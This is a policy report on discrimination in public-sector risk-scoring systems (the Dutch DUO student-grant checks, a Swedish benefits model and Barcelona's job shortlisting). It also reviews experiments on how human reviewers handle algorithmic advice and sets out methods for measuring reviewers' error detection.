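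The education minister's letter to parliament, *Studiefinanciering* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), describes the four steps that DUO followed from 2012 to June 2023. A formula gave every student on the larger grant a score and a risk category. DUO staff then went through the list and chose whom to visit. A contractor visited the address or questioned the neighbours and wrote a report. Finally, DUO decided whether the student lived there. If it decided that the student did not, it reclaimed the extra money and could add a fine.

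Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reproduce the formula:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two upper levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ gives up to 120 points for the combination of age and distance from the parents' address, with the most points for young students who live very close. R₃ adds up to 30 points for some students over 20, depending partly on how old they were when they registered at a separate address. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

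Two 23-year-olds might each live three kilometres from their parents, which gives 55 points, and get nothing under R₃. If one is in the lowest level of vocational education and the other is at university, the vocational student scores 66 and counts as high risk, while the university student scores 44 and counts as medium risk.

The formula did not use origin, whereas the Dutch childcare benefits model had used citizenship. But students in vocational education and students living near their parents were more likely to have a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent was born outside Europe. Age had the opposite effect, because the formula gave younger students more points and students over 22 were more likely to have this background. Someone who examined only age might have concluded that the formula favoured students with a migration background.

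DUO could have defended a difference between groups if the criteria had been good at finding abuse. Amnesty International reports that the developers relied on "experiences" and "common sense". Researchers later evaluated the selection with random samples from 2014 and 2017 and found that age and education did not predict abuse well enough to justify using them. Distance seemed to have some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only for students in higher professional education and at university. The samples dated from the years when the formula was in use, so DUO could probably have discovered this long before 2023.

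### What human selection added

DUO's staff had information that the formula did not use, including how and with whom a student lived. They could have removed students whom the formula had wrongly rated as high risk, and no doubt they sometimes did. But their choices made the disparity between groups much larger.

According to the ministry, the formula labelled students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that staff then chose them for a home visit 6.2 times as often. If staff had drawn names at random from the high-risk list, the ratio would have stayed at about two. Some of the increase may have come from the formula, if staff concentrated on the highest scores and these students were especially common there. That can't explain the whole increase,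 because even among students rated low-risk, staff chose those with a migration background 1.8 times as often.

The audits found no sign that individual officials discriminated deliberately. Unconscious prejudice may have played a part, but the ministry points to the work instructions as another possible cause. Staff were told not to send inspectors to student houses or care institutions. This seems sensible, since a student registered in a student house probably lives there, but it can affect groups unequally. Suppose the list has 1,000 students of Dutch origin, 600 of them in student houses, and 1,000 with a migration background, 200 of them in student houses. Removing these addresses leaves 400 students of Dutch origin and 800 with a migration background, even if every official applies the instruction correctly.

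Other criteria may have had a similar effect. Staff looked at whether relatives lived at the address and how large the home was for the number of residents. A student who lodges with an aunt in a small flat can look suspicious by these standards, and such arrangements may be more common in some communities than others.

These officials had causal power and a fair amount of information about each student, but they lacked figures showing the combined effect of their choices. An official who excluded a student house had no reason to think about the origin of the students left on her list.

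### How the pattern came to light

In June 2023 a group of Dutch news organisations reported that 367 of 376 students (97.6%) whom lawyers had represented against DUO had a migration background. The lawyers had judged the students' backgrounds themselves, and students who hire a lawyer may differ from others whom DUO checked. We estimate from figures in Holstege and colleagues that about 19% of the grant recipients whom the formula rated in 2014 had a non-European background. The lawyers' count also included students with European migration backgrounds, but neither this nor a greater tendency among students with a migration background to hire lawyers seems likely to explain such a large gap.

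Amnesty International found that DUO had failed to properly investigate several credible warnings between 2010 and 2023, including some from its own employees and from lawyers. If the ratio of 6.2 also applied in 2014, about six in ten of the students chosen for visits that year had a non-European background. Officials could well have noticed this from the names on the files, but they could not have told from them whether the selection was skewed or abuse was really more common in that group.

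DUO imposed a financial measure on about 10,000 of the roughly 22,000 students it visited between 2012 and 2023. This 45% hit rate may even have reassured managers, but they could learn nothing from it about the students DUO never visited.

Appeals did not expose the problem either. Over 6,000 of the accused students objected to DUO, and one in five succeeded. Almost 1,500 cases went to court, and students won a quarter of them. These proceedings dealt with whether a particular student lived at a particular address. Amnesty International reports that no court seems to have looked into the selection method before October 2024.

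### Repayment and the next system

The minister stopped the risk-based selection as soon as the journalists published their findings, and DUO began choosing students at random. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. On 29 October 2024 the district court of Overijssel overturned a decision against one student. It held that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, because the selection that led to the visit was discriminatory.

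This reasoning applied to everyone whom DUO had selected in the same way. Two weeks later, the minister announced that DUO would cancel all fines and recovery claims from 2012 to June 2023 that had resulted from the selection process. He estimated that this affected 10,000 students and would cost over €47 million, plus €14 million for administration. He accepted that some students who had deliberately abused the grant would also get their money back. A finding could therefore be factually correct and still be unlawful because of how DUO had chosen whom to investigate.

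DUO began making repayments in September 2025 and expects to finish in 2028. In April 2026 the ministry accepted that the state was also liable for damages, as Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026) explains. It is offering €500 to students who only had a home visit and €2,000 plus interest to those on whom DUO imposed a financial measure. Students in the second group can ask for an individual assessment instead. The ministry expects the damages scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to run until 2030.

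The ministry is also preparing a new risk model, but Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that the ministry doesn't have enough clean data on past checks to validate one. This is predictable because, under the old selection, most visits were to students whom the formula and staff already suspected. The random checks since 2023 are a better source, though there may not yet be enough of them.

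A Dutch state commission on discrimination wants the government to stop all data-driven profiling and check either random samples or everyone, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. Random home visits would bother many honest students for each case of abuse they uncovered. But DUO has tested a milder check, asking randomly chosen students to send a document such as a rental contract, and most did. If asking for a document can settle most cases, random selection burdens honest students much less, and the case for a risk model is weaker.

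### The Swedish Social Insurance Agency

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to select claims for temporary parental benefit for investigation. Parents receive this benefit when they stay home from work to look after a sick child. In November 2024 the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of the model. They reported that it disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. The model was also poor at finding men and well-off people who had claimed wrongly.

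The journalists used 2017 data that the Swedish social insurance inspectorate had collected. The inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the model did not ensure equal treatment, and the agency had disputed that analysis. When the journalists asked about the model, the agency said that it complied with Swedish law but refused to explain in detail how it worked, because doing so could help people avoid detection.

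The agency could fairly have objected that the data were seven years old and that the model might have changed. But it had the newer figures and could have published each group's selection rate without revealing the model's inputs. The people selected would have to be compared with everyone who claims the benefit, because mothers claim it more often than fathers, and women would therefore make up more than half of those selected even in a lottery.

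The Swedish data protection authority began an inspection in 2025. The agency stopped using the model during the inspection, so the authority closed the case in November 2025. The agency said at the time that it had no plans to bring the model back.

### Barcelona's employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, helps employers find candidates among registered jobseekers. A staff member turns each vacancy into search terms, uses them to find candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and draws up a shortlist from the results. The employer then interviews the shortlisted candidates and decides whom to hire.

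In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times. Overall, women and men seemed to do about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The picture changed when she looked at shortlisting for different kinds of jobs. She used the disparate impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of a reference group, here the group with the highest rate:

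disparate impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the reference group

A ratio of 1 means that the agency selects both groups at the same rate. American guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. EU and Spanish law set no such threshold, and Galdón-Clavell uses 0.80 only as a benchmark.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
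|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

For mid-salary jobs, staff shortlisted about 74 of every 1,000 entries for women and 95 of every 1,000 for men, which puts the ratio just below 0.80. The 0.80 threshold is only a rough guide here, because women are also at a clear disadvantage for high-salary jobs, where the ratio is above it.

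The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. In the invented example at the start of this section, the software flags 10% of group A and 5% of group B, a ratio of 2. But it does not flag 90% of group A and 95% of group B, which gives a ratio of 0.95 and would easily pass the American test. An authority that reports on fraud checks should therefore compare the share of each group that it flagged. If it compares the shares it did not flag, it can make almost any disparity look small, because most people are never flagged.

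### Who caused the gap in Barcelona

The audit could not measure how much of the gap came from the software and how much from staff. One person handled each vacancy, and nobody recorded her search terms, her filters or her reasons for leaving a candidate off the shortlist. The available filters included sex and age. Barcelona Activa also did not record which candidates the search had excluded. TalentClue's matching and ranking methods are proprietary, and neither the agency nor the auditor had access to them.

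In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Staff chose the shortlist, so they had at least some part in this drop, but the platform ranked the results and may have placed women lower. If the agency saved each search with its ranked results, it could compare women's share at each step and see where it falls.

The data are seriously incomplete, with gender missing from 24% of the records. That alone is unlikely to explain the result for mid-salary jobs. If 24% of the women in that group had no recorded gender and the men's rate was correct, staff would have had to shortlist nearly 16% of those women to close the gap with men, more than twice the rate for women whose gender was recorded.

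The lack of data on qualifications, skills and experience is a bigger problem, because either the men or the women may have been better suited to some of the jobs. The records do include education level, and candidates with higher education were shortlisted 40–42% less often than high school graduates. Women were overrepresented among the highly educated, so part of the gender gap may reflect a reluctance to shortlist people who seemed overqualified. Such reluctance would still disadvantage women, but the agency would need a different remedy.

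The overall result is also weaker than it looks. Barcelona Activa does not systematically learn what happens after it sends a shortlist to an employer, so its record of hires may be incomplete. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in men's favour in 2017 to less than 1.3 points in 2022. This may be partly because shortlisting became rarer for everyone, falling from about 18% to 9%.

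### Which data an agency needs

An agency can find disparities like these only if it keeps data on everyone its software considers, including people on whom it takes no action:

| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Does the software flag one group more often? | The group of every person it screened |
| Do staff widen the gap or narrow it? | The number from each group at every later step |
| Is there a good reason for the difference? | Results of checks on randomly chosen people, by group |
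| Do similar people get similar results? | Relevant facts about each person, such as qualifications |
| Does the average hide a problem? | Figures for combinations, such as older women |

The first two rows would have been enough to reveal the Dutch disparity, including the part that staff added. Bias tests usually start with the model, as in Amsterdam's work on a welfare fraud model. An agency that tested only its model would have found the ratio of two but missed the ratio of six.

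The last row is hard to fill because the groups quickly become small. The Barcelona audit found that staff shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the rate for men. But there were only 285 entries for non-binary candidates, and about ten led to shortlisting, so a few different decisions would have changed the ratio considerably.

### The data protection objection

Agencies usually know people's age and gender, but they often don't know their ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. Article 9 GDPR restricts the processing of such data, along with data on health. The restriction protects people, because a benefits office that records everyone's ethnicity could use the data to choose whom to investigate, or lose it in a leak.

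But an office without these data cannot easily tell whether a neutral-looking rule harms a protected group. The AI Act allows the use of sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Holstege and colleagues note that it is still uncertain how this exception fits with the GDPR. The exception may also not apply to a simple formula like DUO's, because Amnesty International considers it unclear whether such a formula counts as an AI system.

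An agency could ask people to state their origin voluntarily, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. The British benefits department got too few answers to analyse most characteristics.

### How the Dutch audits obtained group figures

Ad Valvas, the Amsterdam university magazine, reported that the first Dutch inquiries had no hard figures on students' origins and relied on surnames and assessments. The consultancy PwC concluded that DUO had probably checked students in neighbourhoods with many residents of migration background more often than the risk profile would justify. This was useful evidence, but a neighbourhood is a weak indicator of an individual student's origins, and a surname can be misleading.

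Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, already had records of where residents and their parents were born. At DUO's request, it supplied totals for groups of students to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that examines algorithms. It rounded the numbers to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten. The auditors therefore never received any individual student's origin, and DUO did not have to add ethnicity to its files.

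Totals are enough to test the formula, even if nobody knows which students have a non-European background, because the formula depended mainly on education, age and distance. Suppose one combination of these characteristics covers 1,000 students, all rated high-risk, and 40% of them have a non-European background. Another covers 4,000 students, none rated high-risk, and 10% of them have this background. Each combination then includes 400 students with a non-European background, so the formula rates 400 of these 800 students, or 50%, as high-risk. It rates 600 of the other 4,200 students, or 14%, as high-risk.

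The manual selection depended on further details, so it couldn't be reconstructed from the formula. According to NL Times, Algorithm Audit linked the figures on students' backgrounds with DUO's data on the grants and the fraud checks, and found that students with a non-European background were heavily overrepresented at every step.

Other countries can copy this method only if an independent body holds similar data, and the method covers only the characteristics that body records. The Dutch figures do not include religion, for example, and a student whose grandparents immigrated appears in them as Dutch if both parents were born in the Netherlands.

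Holstege and colleagues also tested a method that needs no data on protected groups. Their program divides people into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for clusters that the software rates as high-risk unusually often. They applied it to 214,599 students from 2014 and found three clusters, in which 50%, 19% and 3% of students were rated high-risk. The first contained many vocational students and many who lived near their parents. Using the figures from Statistics Netherlands, the researchers later estimated that 41% of this cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others.

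This works as a first warning, but the DUO case was an easy test. The program grouped students by the same three characteristics that the formula used to score them, so it was likely to find a cluster with high scores. An agency with only the clusters would have learned that its formula singled out vocational students who lived near their parents, which the scoring table already showed, and it would still have had to find out who those students were.

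## What experiments show about people reviewing algorithmic advice

The Barcelona audit could not separate the platform's influence on the shortlists from the staff's. Researchers can separate the two in an experiment, because they randomly assign the advice each person sees and know in advance which advice is discriminatory or wrong. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), ran such an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources (HR) and banking. Like many caseworkers, the participants had to judge people from a few personal details and a computer's grades, though they didn't work in public offices.

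### How the Joint Research Centre set up its test

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, to represent doing a job. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

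The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, each professional chose 12 times between two applicants, either to hire one to do the sums or to lend one the money. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided without a system, 474 saw grades from the fair version and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The researchers warned those using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Every professional earned slightly more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

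### Advice that people mostly ignored

The professionals followed discriminatory and fair advice equally often, but didn't follow either very much. Even when two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, they picked the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) therefore reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's later article, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasised that they were just as likely to follow a system whether or not it was designed to be fair. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who reads only the second might think the professionals usually followed biased advice.

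Gaudeul and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take software's advice even when that advice is better than one's own judgement. It can do more damage than automation bias. Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers override 45% of them without being able to tell right from wrong. They will correct 45 errors, miss 55 and make 405 new ones, so 460 decisions end up wrong.

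The full report on the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares the professionals' results with what they would have achieved by always following the grades:

| | Average loan repayment, in points (banking) | Average correct sums (HR) |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without a system | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic system | 109.8 | 59.9 |
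| Always following the generic system | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals with the fair system | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Always following the fair system | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Without a system, the professionals did no better than random choice, and access to advice did not improve their results. The comparison probably makes the software look better than it is, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 528 applicants. The professionals also had little money to gain from following the advice. At the experiment's exchange rate, an HR participant who always followed the generic system would have earned about 85 cents more on average.

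### Whom the professionals favoured

Only 17% of the professionals said that an applicant's gender was irrelevant to them, and only 10% said so about nationality. When deciding without a system, they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference came from the HR staff, and the bankers did not discriminate by gender. Also without a system, German professionals chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German only about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals chose the two about equally often.

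With the fair system, the advantage for women disappeared. The Commission reports this change, which benefited men, as a reduction in gender bias. The Germans still preferred Germans, although the fair system ignored both nationality and gender. It is hard to see why leaving out a characteristic should remove one bias and not the other. The original gender effect was small and only just statistically significant, so part of its disappearance may be chance.

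The generic system moved choices towards Germans, even among Italian professionals, who had shown no such preference without it. Its effect on choices between men and women is less clear. According to the conference paper, it turned the advantage for women into discrimination against them. The full report's detailed analysis describes this reversal only among male professionals and finds that the gender grades had a marginal influence.

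Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair system to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic system more when it agreed with them. The study's data give little support to the second conclusion, which is known as selective adherence. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either system as with none. Their biases persisted despite the advice, but this does not show that they followed it more readily when it suited them.

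The professionals also misjudged the software and their own use of it. Those given the fair system did not rate it significantly fairer than the others rated the generic one, despite the researchers' warning. People who said they had relied on the advice were no more likely to have followed it. An agency that asks its staff how critically they use a system may therefore learn very little about what they do.

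### What they said about their employers

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who distinguished between their own biases, their organisation's and society's, and saw their role as representing their employer. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination.

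The reviewers also complained that they lacked clear guidance on when to override a recommendation and rarely found out whether a decision had turned out well. Several wanted to see the system's reasoning, but some of them wanted it partly as reassurance that their own decision was right. An explanation used for reassurance will not help them notice when they and the software are both wrong.

Thirteen volunteers, most of them Italian, cannot represent two professions in two countries. But their loyalty to the company is consistent with the Polish caseworkers' reluctance to overrule a profile that their ministry wanted them to use. If such loyalty is widespread, an employer can't rely on its staff's private sense of fairness to correct a discriminatory system, especially one that seems to serve the employer's goals.

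### Three Dutch experiments on automation bias and stereotypes

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested automation bias and selective adherence separately in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* summarises the work for a general audience.

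In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran their third experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, or may have been more careful to give an acceptable answer.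 Repeating the experiment with civil servants in a country without a recent scandal would help to separate these explanations.

The finding on automation bias covers only whether people follow algorithms more than they follow human experts. If 60% of people follow a wrong prediction whether it comes from an algorithm or an expert, the comparison will show no automation bias, yet people will still accept most of the errors. The AI Act's emphasis on awareness of automation bias would do little to help a reviewer who defers just as easily to a colleague.

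*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), a related Dutch study, found that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. This is less troubling than following a stereotype, since their judgement may be sound, but it limits what officials can learn from the software when they are wrong.

### What happens when people can adjust the advice

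None of the studies so far set out to compare the same software with and without a reviewer. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) came closer, in an online experiment with 292 participants. In a prediction task, each participant chose whether to take a recommendation from an algorithm or from another participant. One group had to accept the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

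Sele and Chugunova found that participants preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human 66% of the time. The option to adjust the recommendation raised this preference by 7 percentage points. But participants intervened less often with the least accurate recommendations, and the option to adjust made the final predictions less accurate.

This is the worst pattern a reviewer can show. In a decision that is simply right or wrong, as most benefit decisions are, it would mean that the detection rate is lower than the false override rate. By the earlier formula, review could then reduce errors only if the software were wrong more than half the time.

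An agency might accept some loss of accuracy if making a good tool adjustable persuades more staff to use it. For example, if 66 of 100 officials would use a fixed tool that improves each user's decisions by 10 units, the total benefit is 660 units. If 73 would use an adjustable version, the average benefit per user could fall by only about a tenth, to about 9 units, before the agency was worse off. Many officials, however, cannot choose whether to use a tool. Dutch probation officers, for instance, had to use OxRec, so making its result adjustable could not have increased its use.

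In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), a summary for the Oxford law faculty's blog, Sele and Chugunova expect the balance to depend on how reliable the software is, how much expertise the human has, and whether she can see and understand the information behind the recommendation. Their experiment did not establish how much each factor matters.

### A field experiment in American child protection

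The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection in a US county. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, studied teams of about five social workers who discussed reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The teams had a few minutes per family to decide whether to send an investigator, and they sent one in about 30% of cases.

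About 170 workers took part in the trial, which covered 4,681 cases. In a randomly chosen part of these cases, teams could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The score was based on past child welfare records that the teams could look up anyway. They chose to consult it in at least 73% of the cases where they had the option.

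Grimon and Mills then linked the cases to hospital records. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group, and scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on a broader index of harm. Teams with the score investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall.

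Hospital records avoid a problem with the British evaluation of benefit advances, which treated the official's decision as the truth. A child's broken arm appears in the records whether or not the social workers were right about the family.

### How the teams and the algorithm corrected each other

The teams considered more than the score when choosing which families to investigate. Their notes suggest that the score led them to look at things it did not measure, such as who lived in the household and what had changed since earlier reports. Most of the benefit came in the more complicated cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure. Because the score summarised the family's history, the teams may have had more time to discuss what the caller had just reported.

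The algorithm also seems to have corrected a bias in the teams' decisions. Teams without it investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after Grimon and Mills accounted for differences in risk. When teams had the algorithm, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and there was no clear sign that more of them came to harm. This result is less certain because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Gaps in harm between ethnic and income groups roughly halved, but these changes were not statistically significant at the usual thresholds.

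The workers, in turn, appear to have protected Hispanic and low-income children from the excessive investigation that the algorithm alone would have caused. The evidence for this is weaker because the researchers could not let the algorithm decide real cases by itself. They estimated the results of doing so and concluded that teams with the score would probably do better than the score alone, both at finding children in danger and at treating groups equally.

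### Why the results differ so much

Professionals in the JRC experiment saw only the facts that the software had used. The researchers set it up this way so that both would judge from the same information, but this left the professionals little chance of finding mistakes the software had missed. In the interviews, professionals said their strength was assessing a person's particular situation and softer qualities. They may be overestimating this ability, which the experiment gave them no chance to demonstrate.

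The social workers knew what the caller had said that day, which the score didn't include. In the earlier American study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call workers could also consult other sources when the system displayed a wrong score. A European benefits office could give its reviewers information that its system lacks by letting them telephone the claimant.

Discussion may also have helped. A worker who wants to dismiss a score has to persuade four colleagues, one of whom may remember something that changes her mind. The algorithm reduced disparities more in larger teams. But the county's workers discussed every case in teams, with or without the score, and team sizes were not random, so the trial cannot show that the score would have failed with a single reviewer.

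The reviewers also faced different consequences for a bad decision. A social worker who leaves a child in danger may have to answer for it, whereas an HR professional in the JRC study could lose a few cents. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias, while complex tasks and time pressure increased it. The child protection teams had complex tasks and little time but still did better with the score, so neither complexity nor time pressure rules out good review.

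The experiments also asked different questions:

| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Stakes | What could reveal bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | No advice, fair advice and discriminatory advice | A small payment | The researchers' warning about discrimination |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 1,345 civil servants, and 1,509 people in the earlier experiments | Advice from an algorithm or an expert | Hypothetical teachers | Contradictory evidence beside the prediction |
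| Sele and Chugunova | Online participants | Advice they could or could not adjust | An online prediction task | Mainly their own judgement |
| Grimon and Mills | American social workers | Teams with and without a score | Real families | The caller's report and other records |

European rules on oversight mostly assume that humans improve the software's decisions. Only Sele and Chugunova tested that assumption by randomly giving or withholding the power to intervene, and their participants made the results worse. Grimon and Mills tested a different question, whether software improves human decisions.

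### How far the findings apply to European agencies

Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers still know too little about the real conditions that affect decisions made jointly by humans and automated systems. The experiments leave out several conditions found in an ordinary office, some of which would worsen reviewers' performance and others improve it.

The JRC's participants made only 12 choices each, so they had no time to get used to a reliable system. An official who sees a hundred correct outputs for every wrong one may gradually stop checking, and none of the European experiments could detect this. The JRC's participants also had no backlog and no supervisor who might question an override. Their frequent departures from the advice therefore don't contradict the Polish figure of 1%.

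Experiments can also make bad advice unusually easy to spot. The Dutch participants had the contradictory evidence in front of them, while the British staff who stopped Child Benefit payments usually had little more than the travel match. The DUO staff who chose students for home visits had no figures comparing groups. If professionals in the JRC study gave discriminatory advice as much weight as fair advice even after an explicit warning, there is little reason to expect officials to discount such advice without a warning.

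A real reviewer may be able to consult a file, make phone calls and draw on years of experience with similar people. Experiments whose participants lack these resources will underestimate what a good official can do.

The American trial is also a limited guide to European practice. Its score predicted entry into foster care in a system with its own laws and services, and the county's workers were experienced at allocating investigations. The trial provides little evidence about how an official performs when they must confirm or reject a benefit decision alone.

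### Which conclusions have broader support

The best-supported conclusion is that people are bad at telling good advice from bad when they know no more than the software. The professionals in the JRC's study and the online participants in Sele and Chugunova's both had this difficulty, although the professionals mostly ignored the advice and the online participants liked it. Green went further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concluding that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require of them. The two American child welfare studies are important exceptions, and in both the workers had information that the score did not include.

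Automation bias is less universal than its place in the AI Act suggests. It did not appear in any of the three Dutch experiments, and the JRC found the opposite tendency. It could still occur in a busy office with a usually reliable system, where older research gives reason to expect it. An agency has to find out whether its own reviewers accept too much advice or too little, because encouraging scepticism would make decisions worse among reviewers who already reject good advice.

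The evidence for selective adherence in the strict sense is mixed. It appeared in one Dutch experiment but not in the next, and the JRC's data do not clearly show it. However, experiments repeatedly show that people's own preferences still affect their decisions when an algorithm advises them, so a fair system does not guarantee fair results.

Three of the most quotable findings each rest on a single study: fair advice removed a gender bias, the option to adjust advice increased its use by 7 points, and a risk score reduced injuries to children. The third would matter most if it held elsewhere. Grimon and Mills mention a trial of a similar tool in another American agency, which found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. That trial could not show whether the children were safer, partly because the pandemic disrupted it.

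## Measuring and improving a reviewer's work

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a benefits office usually doesn't know which of its software's outputs are wrong. To find out how many errors its reviewers catch, it can plant test files whose correct outcome it knows. It can also ask a second official to decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the software's output.

### Planting test files

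Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Weapons are very rare in real luggage, so software projects pre-recorded images of them onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require this, and airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too much, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The EDPS adds that screeners learn immediately whether they caught the planted item. A benefits office could adapt the method as follows:

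1. Choose closed cases in which the correct decision is clear, and have two experienced officials confirm it independently.
2. Change the names and other identifying details. Give some files a wrong output of a kind the software really produces, and the others the right one.
3. Mix the files into the reviewers' ordinary work over several months. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which files they are.
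4. Stop each test file before it triggers a letter or a payment.
5. Count the wrong outputs that reviewers corrected and the right ones they changed, and show them what they missed.

Suppose the office plants 200 files with wrong outputs and 400 with right ones. Reviewers correct 60 of the 200, a detection rate of 30%, and wrongly change 20 of the 400, a false override rate of 5%. For a share p measured on n files, the margin of error is about

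±1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The margin of error is roughly 6 percentage points for the detection rate and 2 for the false override rate, so the true detection rate is probably between 24% and 36%. The office shouldn't use these results to rank individual reviewers. If ten reviewers share the files equally, each gets only 20 wrong outputs, and the margin for each reviewer's detection rate grows to 20 points.

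The office now knows that its reviewers miss about seven errors in ten. According to the earlier formula for the error rate after review, reviewers with these two rates reduce errors only if the software is wrong in more than one output in seven (14%). Given the margins of error, that threshold could be anywhere between about 8% and 23%. The test files can't show whether the software's error rate is above the threshold, because the office decided how many of them would be wrong.

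### Blind second decisions

To estimate the software's real error rate, the office draws 400 cases at random from those its reviewers have finished, including cases in which they agreed with the software. Someone removes the software's output, the reviewer's decision and any trace of either, such as a warning colour or a draft letter. A second official, who has enough time and may telephone the claimant, then decides each case from the evidence. If her answer differs from the software's or the first reviewer's, a third official settles the case without knowing where each answer came from.

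If the settled decision differs from the software's output in 40 of the 400 cases, the software's error rate is 10%, give or take 3 points. This is below the 14% threshold, so on the best estimates review increases the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 115 in every 1,000. The two margins overlap, however, so the office would need a larger test to be sure.

The blind sample can also be used to estimate the reviewers' detection rate, though less precisely. If they had corrected 12 of the 40 wrong outputs, the rate would again be 30%, but with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Measuring detection with planted files takes less work, because the office would have to decide about 2,000 cases again to find 200 wrong outputs. The sampled decisions have usually taken effect already, so the office must also correct any errors it finds.

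### Wrongful refusals and wrongful payments

An average detection rate can hide which errors reviewers catch. Software might handle 1,000 cases, correctly refusing 450 people, correctly paying 450, wrongly refusing 50 and wrongly paying 50.

In office A, reviewers overturn 20% of the wrongful refusals and 40% of the wrongful payments. They also change 8% of the correct payments to refusals and 2% of the correct refusals to payments. Office B has the same figures with refusals and payments swapped. Both offices have a detection rate of 30% and a false override rate of 5%.

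| | Software alone | After review in office A | After review in office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 50 | 76 | 39 |
| Wrongful payments | 50 | 39 | 76 |
| All errors | 100 | 115 | 115 |
| Total if each refusal counts three times | 200 | 267 | 193 |

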